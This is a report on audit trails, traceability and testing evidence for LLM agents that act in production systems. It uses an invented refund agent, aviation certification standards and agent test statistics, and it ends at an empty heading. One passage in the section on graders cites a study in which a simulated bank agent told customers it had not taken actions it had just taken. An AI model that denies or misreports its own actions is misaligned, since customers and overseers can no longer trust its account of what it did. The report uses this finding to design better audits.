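# Audit trails and traceability for LLM agents that act in production systems

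## Audit trails, traceability and agents that act

An audit trail is a time-ordered record of actions and decisions that an organisation keeps so that someone other than the operator can later establish what happened. Traceability is the ability to follow recorded links, in both directions, between a requirement, its implementation, its tests and what happened in operation. Accountants, security engineers and software developers worked out these ideas for clerks and ordinary programs, whose behaviour had been specified in advance.

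An LLM agent does not fit that picture well. A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from a large body of text how to continue a given text, and an agent is such a model together with tools that let it act, for example by querying a database, sending a message or paying out money. The model is a learned component, meaning that its behaviour comes from training rather than from code that someone wrote. When an agent issues a refund or changes a server's configuration, the effect remains, and a customer or a regulator may want it explained months later. No line inside the model gives the reason, so the explanation has to come from the records around it.

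Outsiders rarely see what agents do, so it is hard to measure how widely they act. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute estimated use from tool downloads. The study collected 177,436 public tools built for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside systems, and sorted them by whether they read data, analyse it or change something. Tools that change something rose from 27% of estimated use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Downloads are only a proxy for use, because a developer may install a tool that no agent ever calls.

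Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers 998,481 actual calls, all from customers of one model provider. Nearly half were for software engineering. Some 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and 0.8%, or about 8,000 calls, appeared irreversible, such as an email to a customer. Anthropic's own model, Claude, classified the calls. Anthropic could not tell whether the financial trades that Claude ordered went through, because a model provider sees the request for an action, while whoever runs the agent has the proof that money moved.

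### Where the two ideas come from

The audit trail began in bookkeeping. A clerk recorded a transaction on a source document, such as an invoice, copied it into a journal in date order and posted it to an account in the ledger. An auditor who doubted a balance could trace it from the ledger to the journal line, and from there to the invoice. When firms moved their books onto computers, the machine could calculate the totals without printing a journal. Most firms printed one anyway, although it took extra running time, largely because they wanted to keep the ability to reconstruct a transaction.

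Computer security borrowed the term and shifted the emphasis from sums to people. The US National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Audit in Trusted Systems* (1987), written for systems that handle classified and other sensitive data, adopted a Defense Department objective that audit data be detailed enough to trace an event to the individual or process that performed it or on whose behalf it was performed. The required fields included the date and time, the person's identifier, the type of event and whether it succeeded. *Audit Trails*, a 1997 bulletin from the US standards institute NIST, called for much the same information: the time, the user, the program or command, and the result. One definition in NIST's glossary entry *audit trail* adds that the record must be sufficient for someone to reconstruct and examine the sequence of events from beginning to result.

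Traceability has a separate history in software engineering. A large project usually starts from a requirements specification, which lists what the system must do. Problems arise when somebody changes a requirement and nobody knows which code and tests depend on it. For *An Analysis of the Requirements Traceability Problem*, Gotel and Finkelstein (1994) spent a year gathering evidence from more than 100 practitioners and reviewed over 100 tools. The practitioners disagreed about what traceability meant. Gotel and Finkelstein proposed defining it as the ability to "describe and follow the life of a requirement", both forwards from its origins into deployment and use, and backwards. They divided that life into the periods before and after the requirement enters the specification. Existing tools mainly covered the second period, but most of the problems that people blamed on poor traceability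 arose in the first, when projects kept little record of how a requirement had come about.

The basic unit is the trace link, a recorded connection between two items, such as a requirement and a test. *Traceability Fundamentals*, by Gotel, Cleland-Huang and colleagues, later gave the field a shared vocabulary for links and the items they join. A link runs from a source to a target, though people can follow it either way. It records that somebody asserted a connection, but the link alone doesn't show whether the test exercises the requirement.

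### One run of a refund agent

Suppose that an online shop runs an agent that answers customers who want their money back. The shop, the agent and its customers are invented. The shop has laid down two requirements:

- R1: no refund above 200 euros goes out without a named employee's approval.
- R2: the agent never promises a customer something the refund policy does not grant.

A customer writes that a 240-euro coffee machine arrived broken, and an agent issues a refund. The agent runs in a loop that is mostly ordinary code. The harness is all the code that runs between model calls. It builds the prompt (the text that goes into the model), executes tool calls, shortens the history when it grows too long and keeps memory. A tool call is a structured request by the model that the harness turns into an action, such as a database query or a payment.

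| Step | What happens in this run | Written or learned |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The customer's message arrives | Neither: text from outside |
| Prompt assembly | The harness joins the shop's instructions, the refund policy, a list of tools and the message into one input | Written code |
| Model output | The model returns a tool call: look up this order | Learned |
| Check | A gate, a piece of ordinary code, compares the call with fixed rules and lets it through | Written code |
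| Execution | The harness queries the order database, which returns the price and the delivery date | Written code |
| Result returned | The harness adds the result to the history and sends the longer input to the model | Written code |
| Next step | The model proposes a refund of 240 euros | Learned |
| Check | The gate holds the payment until an employee approves it | Written code, and a person |
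| Execution | The harness calls the payment system | Written code |
| Reply | The model, having received the payment result, writes a message to the customer and requests no further tool | Learned |

Runs of this length are common. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) reports that 68% of the deployed agents in its survey took fewer than ten steps before a person had to step in, and that 16 of the 20 deployments it studied in detail followed a workflow people had set in advance.

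The model produces text, and the harness carries out the resulting actions in the payment system, so code can inspect and record every action. How much that inspection reveals depends on the tool. A refund tool takes an order number and an amount, so the tool call fully describes the action. If the shop instead gave the agent a web browser to click through the payment provider's site, the call might contain only screen coordinates. Stein attributes the growth in action tools largely to general-purpose tools like the browser, which let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer.

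The line between written and learned is also less clear than it looks in the table. An employee wrote the shop's instructions, but they are not code. A sentence in the prompt that forbids generous promises makes such promises less likely but cannot rule them out. A harness may also call a model itself, for instance to summarise a history that has grown too long. From then on the agent works from a text that no person wrote, and an error in the summary can affect every later step.

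### Why R1 and R2 need different evidence

An auditor can check R1 without reading the conversation. For each payment above 200 euros, the records must contain an approval that refers to that payment, names someone who was an employee at the time, and came before the money left. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, call a rule of this kind a structural policy, meaning that recorded fields alone decide it. The outcome can be "complied", "violated" or "undecidable from the record". If the shop's log stores "approved: yes" but not who approved, nobody can decide R1 from that log for any large refund, however many events it holds. Nian and colleagues prove that, in general, a rule is undecidable if a required field is missing from every relevant record, though they concede that this is not a deep result. The shop therefore has to choose its fields before a dispute arises.

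Even R1 is ambiguous. If the agent pays the 240 euros as two refunds of 120, each refund satisfies R1 as written. Whether the shop meant to allow this depends on why it chose the limit, and Gotel and Finkelstein found that this early part of a requirement's life is poorly recorded.

R2 is a harder kind of rule to check. Suppose the refund policy promises the money within 14 days and doesn't mention postage, and the agent tells a customer that she will have the full amount by Friday and need not worry about the cost of sending the machine back. The statement about postage looks like a promise that the policy does not grant, while the one about Friday might be a promise or a guess about how fast the bank works, and two careful readers could disagree. Even a complete log of the message would not settle the question, because no field records whether a statement is a promise. A list of forbidden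 words would catch "guarantee" but miss most of the other ways people make promises. The shop could have a second model judge the messages, but someone would then have to decide how far to trust that model. Nian and colleagues limit their framework to structural policies and list rules about meaning as an open problem.

### Evidence for an outsider

Companies that run agents already collect a lot of data about them for observability, which means instrumenting a running system so that its engineers can see what it is doing and find faults. A typical tool shows each model call in a run, how long it took, what it cost and where an error occurred. Much of this data also belongs in an audit trail, and the older literature did not sharply separate the two uses. In 1997, NIST described audit trails as a support for daily operations, a kind of insurance policy, or both.

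The two kinds of record differ in who has to rely on them. An engineer who wonders why refunds are slow can work from one run in a hundred, delete the data after two weeks and ask a colleague about anything unclear. A customer's lawyer needs the one run that concerns her client, cannot ask the colleague, and may suspect that the shop altered the log before handing it over. Nian and colleagues argue that a dashboard can show prompts and tool names and still be inadequate for her if it leaves out approvals, the identity of the caller or any protection against later edits. Their argument is persuasive as reasoning from what each kind of record is for. It is weaker as a finding about current products, because the only work on observability in their comparison is a 2024 survey of 17 tools, and their supporting experiments all use software they built themselves.

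### What an investigator asks

An investigator looking into the 240 euros wants to know what happened, on what input, under which version of the system, by whose authority, and whether a rule was broken. Nian and colleagues turn a similar list into five dimensions of auditability. The question about versions is easy to underrate, and it is the one older audit trails could most easily neglect. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) illustrates it with an invented bank whose assistant steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. Months later, the bank's reviewers need to know which model version was live in that channel, which prompt template and generation settings were active, who had approved the deployment, and whether anyone had pushed through an emergency fix. According to the paper, many organisations keep such details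 in experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads, though it gives no count.

They propose an audit trail that links technical changes to the approvals behind them. Nian and colleagues object that this trail covers the model's lifecycle, from training through deployment to monitoring, but not the individual tool calls, retries and approvals of a running agent. An investigator needs both kinds of record and a way to link them.

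The joined chain for R1 starts with the requirement, which has an owner and a stated reason. A test links to the requirement, for example a trial in which the agent tries to refund 240 euros without approval and no money may be paid out. A release specifies the combination of model, prompt, tools, rules and harness that went live, and links to the test results for that exact combination. In operation, the gate decides on each proposed payment under the current release's rules. The action record then contains the call, the gate's decision, the approver, the result and the release identifier.

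An investigation usually starts with a line on a bank statement and works back through the action record and the gate decision to the release, its tests and R1. One missing identifier is enough to stop it. If the action record lacks the release identifier, the investigator cannot tell which test report applies to the payment.

The same chain exists for R2, but nearly every link is weaker. Tests can only sample the messages that the agent might write, and the gate has no field to compare with the refund policy. The action record can supply the exact message, the version of the policy in the prompt, and the release that produced the reply, so people can at least argue about the relevant sentence.

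## Tracing requirements into learned behaviour

The first link in the chain for R1 runs from the requirement to whatever implements it, and aviation has some of the strictest rules for that link. Its basic software standard, DO-178C, sorts onboard software into levels by the harm a failure could do, from A (catastrophic) to E (no effect on safety). Developers must keep two-way links between source code, tests and requirements at every level of detail (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022, *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*).

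For example, the gate that holds large refunds is ordinary code whose high-level requirement is R1. A developer turns R1 into low-level requirements detailed enough to write code from, such as holding the payment if the amount is above 200.00 euros and the approval field is empty. The code is a few lines long, and the tests try 200.00, 200.01 and 240.00 euros, with and without an approval. A reviewer can follow the links forwards from R1 to confirm that the requirement has code and that the code has tests. Doing this for every requirement shows that the implementation is complete.

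Tracing backwards from code to requirements can reveal code that should not be there. Suppose a developer once added a branch that approves any refund for customers marked as VIPs. No requirement mentions VIPs, so no test written from the requirements runs that branch. DO-178C requires developers to measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code the requirement-based tests run, and this would show that the VIP branch never ran. Somebody then has to work out whether a requirement is missing, a test is missing, or the branch is an unintended function that the shop should remove.

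All of this is relative to the written requirements, so the loophole of two 120-euro refunds would survive in perfectly traced code.

### Why the link stops at the weights

A neural network, the kind of program that underlies an LLM, contains very little code of this sort. Its code multiplies and adds long arrays of numbers, called weights, which a training algorithm has set. Dmitriev and colleagues assume that matching particular weights to particular functions is practically impossible because people cannot read the weights. They conclude that nobody can meet DO-178C's traceability objectives for the model itself.

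A team can easily reach 100% structural coverage of a neural network's code, but doing so tells them nothing about unintended functions. Dmitriev and colleagues cite work in which one randomly picked input ran all of a network's code, because the code has so few branches. Treating the weights as a configuration table, which DO-178C allows developers to handle separately from code, doesn't help either. The team would then have to verify all the behaviour that results from the table's contents, which Dmitriev and colleagues consider impossible for a large model.

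The workflow can still be used at Level D, the lowest level with any effect on safety. It treats the trained model itself as a set of low-level requirements, for which DO-178C has no objectives at Level D. The high-level requirements stay in ordinary text, and the team tests the finished software against them. This is a legitimate reading of the standard, but it works only because Level D does not require anyone to check the missing link between the high-level requirements and the model.

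Dmitriev and colleagues were considering networks smaller than an LLM, for tasks such as spotting debris on a runway. Their argument doesn't depend on the task, though, and a larger model is presumably harder to interpret. The argument's weak point is its central step, which is an assumption.

If links to individual weights are too fine, the shop could trace R2 to the model as a whole, but that link would carry almost no information. R1, R2 and every other requirement would point to the same file, whether or not the model had learned to respect a refund policy. Aviation is moving towards a similar approach. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the draft aviation standard for machine learning, defines a unit made up of one or more models and their data processing, which developers treat as a single entity for assurance. The unit is useful for deciding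 where the special rules begin and end, but tracing requirements to it would have the same problem.

A more serious challenge comes from interpretability research, which tries to work out what the parts of a trained model do. If researchers found a pattern of activity that appears whenever the model is about to promise something, they would have the start of a forward link for R2, and evidence against the claim that nobody can tie any part of a model to a function. But tracing backward requires an inventory of everything in the weights that could produce a promise. A partial map cannot provide that, because the unintended function may be in the unmapped part. The map would also be the researchers' inference about the model, which they would have to test, whereas a line of code is what actually runs.

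Aviation's rule-makers have not changed their position. In August 2025, slides from SAE International and EUROCAE still described the low-level design that training produces as "not directly traceable to functional needs". In September 2026, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) told a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities that the behaviour of such systems may be hard to describe fully by breaking requirements down. Neither document reviews the interpretability literature, so they are evidence of what regulators accept, not of what the science supports. The conclusion of Dmitriev and colleagues seems sound for completeness and unintended functions, but less so for single, well-studied behaviours.

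### What aviation accepts instead

Regulators now want requirements traced to material that people can still read. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for two helicopter makers and an avionics company, compares the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) with its American counterpart, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). EASA's guidance is based on "learning assurance", which is planned work to show that the team has found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model meets its requirements and handles inputs it has not seen before.

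The team writes quality requirements for the training data and checks the data against them. It documents the path from raw data through the training runs to the deployed model, so that an auditor can see how each version was made. It then tests the trained model on independent data and shows that moving the model onto the aircraft's hardware did not make it worse. Engineers draw this process as a W because it adds a second V, for data and training, to the traditional V that runs from requirements down to code and back up through testing.

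With these records an investigator can find out which data and training run produced a faulty version, but not where in the model a requirement is implemented or whether the model also does something nobody wanted. EASA deals with part of that gap by keeping the technology away from the most dangerous functions. At first it will accept only models trained offline on labelled examples, and none at levels A or B. It also wants explanations of a model's outputs, such as heatmaps showing which parts of an image mattered, and expects extra safety measures where full insight isn't possible.

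The FAA worries instead that the draft standard puts too much weight on the development process and too little on the finished model. It wants applicants to show how closely the model's output matches the expected output, how large its errors are likely to be, how much a small change in the input shifts the result, and whether the data covers the range of valid inputs. One approval route already exists. Collins Aerospace built a small neural network that suggests a cruising altitude to the pilot, chose it because a wrong suggestion would do little harm (Level D), and gave the FAA a description of the network, its training data and its test results. The FAA agreed that such evidence could satisfy the existing rules. Cofer works for Collins, so this is the applicant's account, but it shows that a regulator can accept a learned component even when requirements aren't traced into its weights.

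The common standard, ARP6983 (ED-324 in Europe), is late. The first ballot in April 2025 drew about 1,800 comments, and EUROCAE opened the draft to outside comment in August (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). An older copy of the working group's page gave a publication target of the end of 2025. The target then moved to June 2026, and the current page, EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence*, lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026. The first issue will cover only supervised, offline learning, up to Level C. A second issue will cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its outputs. LLM developers commonly use reinforcement learning, so most LLMs would fall outside the first issue.

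EASA's own rules are also unfinished. On 10 November 2025 it published a Notice of Proposed Amendment, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness. EASA presents the notice as its response to the EU's AI Act, and Bailey (2026), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, describes it as the first part of a two-stage proposal. EASA's September 2026 list of its recent work included no second notice. The newest item was a draft of the guidance behind the rules, Concept Paper Proposed Issue 03, dated 3 June 2026 and open for comments until 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning and operations that don't require a human user to be present (EASA, 2026).

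### The refund agent on a bought-in model

The shop is in a worse position than an aircraft manufacturer because it rents its model from a provider that shares neither the training data nor the record of the training runs. It can test the finished model in its intended use, but it can't produce the rest of the evidence that EASA wants. The FAA's approach concentrates on the finished model, which seems to suit the shop better, but it assumes that data can cover the range of valid inputs. That assumption holds for an altitude adviser but not for a refund agent, because customers can write anything to it.

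So the shop has to link its requirements to things it controls: a sentence in the prompt, a rule in the gate, a test, or a check by a person. A traceability table for the two requirements could look like this.

| | R1: approval above 200 euros | R2: no promise beyond the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt instruction | P1 tells the agent to request approval for large refunds | P2 tells the agent to promise only what the refund policy grants, and includes the policy |
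| Gate rule | G1 holds every refund call above 200 euros until a named employee approves it | None: no recorded field shows whether a sentence is a promise |
| Test | T1 attempts refunds of 200.00, 200.01 and 240.00 euros, with and without approval | T2 runs sample conversations in which customers press for free postage or a fixed date, and a reader judges the replies |
| Human check | H1: an employee decides on each held refund | H2: an employee reads a weekly sample of sent messages |
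| If the model ignores the instruction | The payment still waits | The promise reaches the customer |
| Traced backwards | Every line of G1 leads to R1 | P2 leads to R2, but the model's learned habits lead to no requirement |

The trace for R1 bypasses the model. If the shop deleted P1, the agent might propose more payments that were then blocked, but none above 200 euros would go out through the refund tool without approval. G1 is ordinary code, so the shop could apply the full DO-178C process to it.

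The model itself implements R2. P2 is the only item in that column that takes effect before a live message goes out. T2 is only a sample, and the number of runs needed to support a claim is a statistical question. H2 finds a bad promise after the customer has read it. The shop could build a gate for R2 by allowing only replies that an employee has written in advance, but that would also block many harmless answers, and customers would lose most of the benefit of talking to an LLM.

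Tracing backwards is still worthwhile for the prompt itself. The shop's instructions might contain "Be generous with loyal customers," a line left over from an old campaign. No requirement explains it, and it works against R2. A reviewer who links every sentence of the prompt to a requirement will notice that this one has none, much as a coverage tool exposes the VIP branch. She cannot tell from the text how strongly the sentence affects the replies. The effect can be large. *When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (Yan, 2026) cites earlier work in which removing one sentence about an agent's scope raised its rate of out-of-scope actions from 0 to 17.1%. To find out, the shop would have to delete the line and test again.

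### "Do not" in prose and a deny rule

P1 and G1 express the same requirement in two forms. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has the same pairing. Developers write plain-language instructions in a file called CLAUDE.md, which the model reads and interprets. They can also set separate permission rules. A deny rule contains a pattern, such as a command, and the platform blocks any matching action before the agent can take it, regardless of how the model interprets the instructions.

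Some instructions translate directly into deny rules. "Never run npm publish" forbids a command that releases a software package to the public, and a deny rule can match that command. "Never put customer secrets in logs" can appear in the same file but has no equivalent rule, because someone or something has to judge what a secret is and whether a given output is a log.

Yan measured how often a written rule translates directly into a built-in control. The sample was 481 public repositories with a CLAUDE.md file, found through a GitHub search in August 2026. A simple program split each file into lines or sentences and kept those with words such as "must", "never" or "do not", which gave 4,661 candidate segments. An LLM then judged whether ignoring each segment could cause a security or privacy harm, and whether Claude Code already had a built-in control for it. The control had to cover the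 action, its target, the condition that makes the action wrong, and who must approve it. A control that would also block many safe actions did not count.

The LLM marked 870 segments as security-related and found a matching control for 144 of them (16.6%). To check this, two security practitioners independently labelled the same 180 segments without seeing the LLM's answers. They agreed on the match for 111 of the 115 segments that both considered security-related. After Yan settled the disagreements using the strict standard, the estimate fell to 4.4% (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.7%). One practitioner's looser reading gave 14.3%. Yan therefore reports a range of about 4 to 16% and treats 4.4% as the main result.

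Most of the difference comes from requirements with conditions. "Run npm publish only when cutting a release" mentions a command that a deny rule can match, and the LLM tended to count that as sufficient. But a deny rule would also block the command during a release, so it doesn't meet the strict standard. R1 is also conditional, since it allows large refunds under a condition, and G1 works only because the gate can look up the approval.

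A practitioner read 50 of the files in full and found 95 security rules, but the program had extracted only 63 of them (66.3%). It missed, for example, rules phrased as flat statements and rules split between a heading and the text below it. The percentages therefore apply only to the rules it extracted. The LLM also overlooked about a third of the security rules among the candidates, so 870 is probably too low.

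Some of the 95.6% of rules without a match may still be protected, because Yan counted only controls that need no extra code. A team may enforce a rule with its own script or with an automatic check before code is merged, and the study did not look for either. R1, for example, might well count as unmatched in an off-the-shelf product, although a few lines of code can enforce it. Yan also did not check whether the repositories had switched on the controls that did match. The sample leans towards small, new projects, and 58% of the repositories had no stars, which GitHub users give to show approval. On a second collection of files, the LLM found matches for 25.1% of the rules, but no person checked those labels.

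The more useful finding for traceability may be that developers can't tell from a rule's wording, however firm, whether a control enforces it. By the LLM's count, 23% of the rules that began with "never" had a matching control, against 19% for "do not" and 7% for "must", with wide and overlapping margins of error. Yan suggests that platforms show next to each rule whether a control backs it, and mark rules without one as advisory. The shop can do this by hand, since the gate row of its table contains that information.

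### Recovering missing links with a model

Many systems have no such table, so somebody has to reconstruct the links afterwards. Coding agents add to the problem because they usually write code without linking it to the requirement or prompt behind it, as Banerjee, Abualhaija and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Requirement-to-Code Traceability Through Single-Agent and Multi-Agent Approaches*. They tested whether an LLM could find the links in three Java projects, from tourism, healthcare and aerospace, whose correct links were already known. True links are rare in such projects. In the healthcare project, 286 of the 29,606 possible pairs of requirement and file are real links.

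The results below give precision, the share of proposed links that are correct, and recall, the share of real links that the method finds. All four methods used GPT-5, from August 2025, so they may do better with newer models.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the 20 most similar files, then judge each one | 43.6% | 42.3% |
| Read the whole codebase, same cautious prompt | 43.5% | 50.4% |
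| Read the whole codebase, with instructions to prefer false links to missed ones | 17.8% | 80.9% |
| Two instances argue for and against each link and another decides, with the same preference | 24.5% | 71.0% |

Banerjee and colleagues emphasise the advantage of reading the whole codebase. This does help, since the search step had already lost 134 of the 286 healthcare links before the model assessed any. But with the prompt held constant, reading the whole codebase raised recall by only about 8 percentage points. The other 30 or so came from telling the model to risk proposing false links rather than miss true ones. On the healthcare project, this version proposed 2,119 links, of which 245 were correct. A person would have to check them all and would still miss 41 true links.

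Higher figures in this field need scrutiny. *TraceLLM* (Alturayeif, Ahmad and Hassine, 2026) describes an earlier study with 38% precision and 85% recall, and points out that its prompts were designed on the same data used for the reported scores. The paper recommends LLMs for proposing candidate links that human analysts then confirm.

The shop should stop at about the same point. A model could search the shop's old code for whatever implements R1 and propose links, which would save an employee some reading as long as the employee checks them. An auditor would also need to distinguish these links from ones that a developer recorded while writing the code, so the table should record who or what proposed each link, who confirmed it, and when.

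## Tests as evidence for a requirement

The traceability table links R1 to test T1 and R2 to test T2, but a pass is much stronger evidence for R1. T1 exercises G1, the gate rule for large refunds. G1 is ordinary code that returns the same result whenever it receives the same call and the same approval record, so one attempt on each side of the limit is enough to show what it does there. A tester can also list every state of the approval that matters: missing, given by a current employee, given by someone who has left, given for a different payment, or given too late. Combined with T1's three amounts, these states make 15 cases. If G1 handles them all correctly, the shop doesn't need to repeat the test until somebody changes the code.

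T2 runs conversations through the model. An LLM normally picks each next word at random from a weighted set of options, so the same question about postage can get a careful answer in one run and a promise in the next. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, sent agents identical requests many times and compared the tool calls. Average consistency was 0.87 for the choice and order of tools, but only 0.69 for the arguments, such as an amount or an order number. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested whether a small 2024 model, Llama 3.1 8B, refused harmful requests, and found that for 7.5% of the prompts a single run would have given a different verdict from the majority of 20 runs. A pass on T2 is therefore only one sample of the model's behavior, so the link from R2 to T2 should carry a failure rate and an uncertainty interval instead of a tick.

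### What 300 clean runs prove

Suppose T2 consists of 300 different conversations and nobody finds a bad promise in any of them. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If the agent breaks R2 in a share p of conversations, the chance that n conversations are all clean is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is very close to 3/n because ln 0.05 is about −3.

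For 300 clean runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. If the shop handles 10,000 conversations a day, the test is compatible with up to about 100 broken promises a day. Lowering the bound to one a day would take 30,000 clean runs. A single failure among the 300 runs would raise the bound from about 1% to about 1.6%.

*Bellman Language Models* (2026) applies the same rule to agent conversations, provided that the tester fixes n in advance and future conversations come from the same mix as the tested ones. If the mix changes, the tester has to restart the count. A team that keeps rerunning T2 until a batch has no failures can't claim the 1% bound. A bound also can't be calculated from "0% failures" alone. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that such a figure can't be interpreted without a count, a sampling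 rule and a definition of failure.

The runs must also be independent, so running 30 conversations ten times each is not as good as running 300 different conversations once each. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) gives the variance of an average pass rate over M cases with N runs each as τ²/M + q/(MN), where τ² measures how much the true pass rates differ between cases and q measures the randomness between runs of one case. Extra runs per case shrink only the q term. In the paper's simulation of 20 tasks with 20 runs each, the correct standard error was 7.3 percentage points, while treating the 400 runs as independent gave 2.5.

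With a fixed budget, the shop gets the best estimate of its overall failure rate by using each conversation once. Repeating a conversation helps show whether that case is unstable. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) found that estimates for a single prompt settled after roughly 20 to 50 runs.

### Repeated success and comparing versions

If eight customers ask the same question about postage, the shop needs all eight replies to follow its policy. Pass^k is the chance that all k attempts at the same case succeed. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability 0.9, pass^8 is 0.9^8, or about 0.43. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, so pass@8 would be almost 1. Pass@k suits a programmer who can discard bad drafts, but it doesn't suit the shop, which can't take back a promise to a customer.

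Evaluators have to calculate pass^8 for each case and then average the results. If half the cases always succeed and the other half succeed 80% of the time, the average success rate is still 0.9, but pass^8 is 0.58. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites an early result from τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, succeeded on 61% of the retail tasks in a single attempt, but on only 25% in all eight attempts. If every task had the same 61% chance of success, the figure for eight attempts would have been 2%, so the agent must have been reliable on some tasks and poor on others.

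Small samples also make pass^k look better than it is. If an agent succeeds in 18 of 20 runs, estimating pass^8 as 0.9 to the eighth power gives 0.43, but Milletarì and Kundu show that this method is biased upwards. The unbiased estimate is 0.35, the share of all possible groups of eight runs that contain no failure.

When the shop changes its model or prompt, it should run the old and new versions on the same cases. Cases with the same result under both versions don't help show which is better, so the usual test, McNemar's, counts only the cases where the results differ. *The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026) used this test to check whether an agent in a simulated bank broke fewer rules when the same model, in a separate call, reviewed each action before it ran. Of 624 pairs of runs, 24 had a violation only without the reviewer and 4 only with it. If the reviewer made no difference, each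 of those 28 pairs would be equally likely to go either way, and a split this uneven would occur less than once in a thousand times.

An agent's average test score can improve even when the agent has developed a new fault. Milletarì and Kundu report that extra training raised a model's mean pass rate on banking support tasks from 47.9% to 62.4%, while the observed rate fell on 28 of the 104 tasks. Some of those falls are probably noise. Still, a shop that compared only averages could miss that the new version of its agent had started to promise free postage, so it should keep the results for each test case.

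### The grader's own errors

Code can grade R1 from the payment log. For R2, a person or another model has to decide whether a reply goes beyond the policy, and either can reject an acceptable reply or pass a bad one. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows how these errors affect the measured pass rate. If θ is the true share of acceptable replies, s the share of acceptable replies that the grader passes, and t the share of bad replies that it rejects, the expected pass rate is θs + (1 − θ)(1 − t).

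Suppose 1% of replies break R2, and the grader catches 90% of those but also flags 2% of the good ones. It will flag about 2.9% of all replies, nearly three times the true rate. If the shop knows s and t, it can correct for this:

θ = (observed pass rate + t − 1) / (s + t − 1)

An observed pass rate of 97.1% then corrects to the true rate of 99%. The same grader errors also weaken the evidence from a test with no observed failures. If the grader misses half of all bad promises, the upper bound on their rate doubles from 3/n to 6/n, so 300 verdicts with no failures show only that the rate is below about 2%.

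The shop has to estimate s and t from replies that people have labelled, which adds uncertainty. In one example from Lee and colleagues, the grader accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones. About 200 labelled answers were needed to get an interval narrower than ten percentage points, however large the test was. An interval that wide is far too coarse for a failure rate near 1%. For a failure this rare, employees would do better to read every flagged reply and a random sample of those that passed.

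The labels may not carry over to the next model either. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports that a grader could barely tell right from wrong biology answers when one model had written them, but did noticeably better on another model's answers. Using one calibration for both models made the better model look worse, with high apparent confidence. The shop should therefore label a fresh sample whenever it changes the model.

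Rule-based graders can fail too. *Write Once, Check Many* (2026) describes an audit of labels for τ-bench conversations in which a rule treated a booking from JFK airport as unrequested because the customer had said "New York".

The grader also needs the right evidence for each requirement. Huyut found 287 episodes in which the bank's agent broke a rule, and in 26% of them the agent told the customer that it had not taken an action it had just taken. Someone reading only the conversation would have recorded a correct refusal. The percentage is approximate because the test's scripted follow-up question may have encouraged such denials. Still, the denials are a good reason to grade R1 from the payment record and R2 from the messages.

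### Results belong to a model and a harness

Huyut's main experiment tested each of four models on 156 cases under five harnesses. One harness supplied the full bank manual and let the model call tools step by step, while another made the model search for the relevant policy section. Qwen3.8-flash-next handled 93.6% of cases correctly under the harness with a reviewer but only 82.1% when it had to search for the policy, which moved it from first to last among the four models. Another model's results barely changed. Averaged over all four models, the harnesses differed by only 4.8 points, and the test for whether the harness effect depends on the model fell just short of significance (p = 0.07). Huyut also cites a study of six models in which the harness explained just 0.5% of the variation in safety scores.

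The average effect may therefore well be small, but the shop runs one model in one harness and can't infer from the average how that pair behaves. Differences can also be large in programming tests. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on one benchmark under a standard harness and 55.4% under Claude Code, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026). Some of these gaps depend on how well somebody connected the harness to the test. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a harness that scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one. It also points out that a claim about harnesses needs a comparison with reruns of the same setup, since scores vary even when nothing has changed.

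For the shop, a new way of shortening the history can make old T2 results out of date, just as a new model can. T1's results for G1 stay valid after either change, as long as every refund still goes through the gate.

### What the test record has to hold

Years later, an investigator may have only the test record to go on. A usable record of one T2 run could look like this.

| Field | Invented example | Why the investigator needs it |
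|---|---|---|
| Requirement identifier | R2, version 3 | To know which promise the test was about |
| Case version | T2 case set, version 7, and how the shop chose the cases | To see what customers asked and which refund policy applied |
| Release manifest | The list of exact versions of model, prompt, tools, rules and harness | To match the result to the release that was live |
| Number of runs | 300 cases, one run each, fixed in advance | To calculate the bound |
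| Results | Verdict for each case and run | To compare versions case by case |
| Grader version | Grading model and prompt, error rates on labelled replies, names of human readers | To correct the result or repeat the grading |
| Raw transcripts | Every message, tool call and tool result | To check the verdicts |

The manifest needs more detail about the harness than a version number may convey. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) recommends that reports specify the tool definitions, the rules for cutting and summarising text, and the memory policy.

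The raw transcripts take up the most space, but they let the shop correct grading mistakes. If a reader later decides that "don't worry about the postage" counts as a promise, the shop can grade the old replies again. Running the test again would produce different replies, and the provider may have withdrawn the model by then.

### When the test itself is at fault

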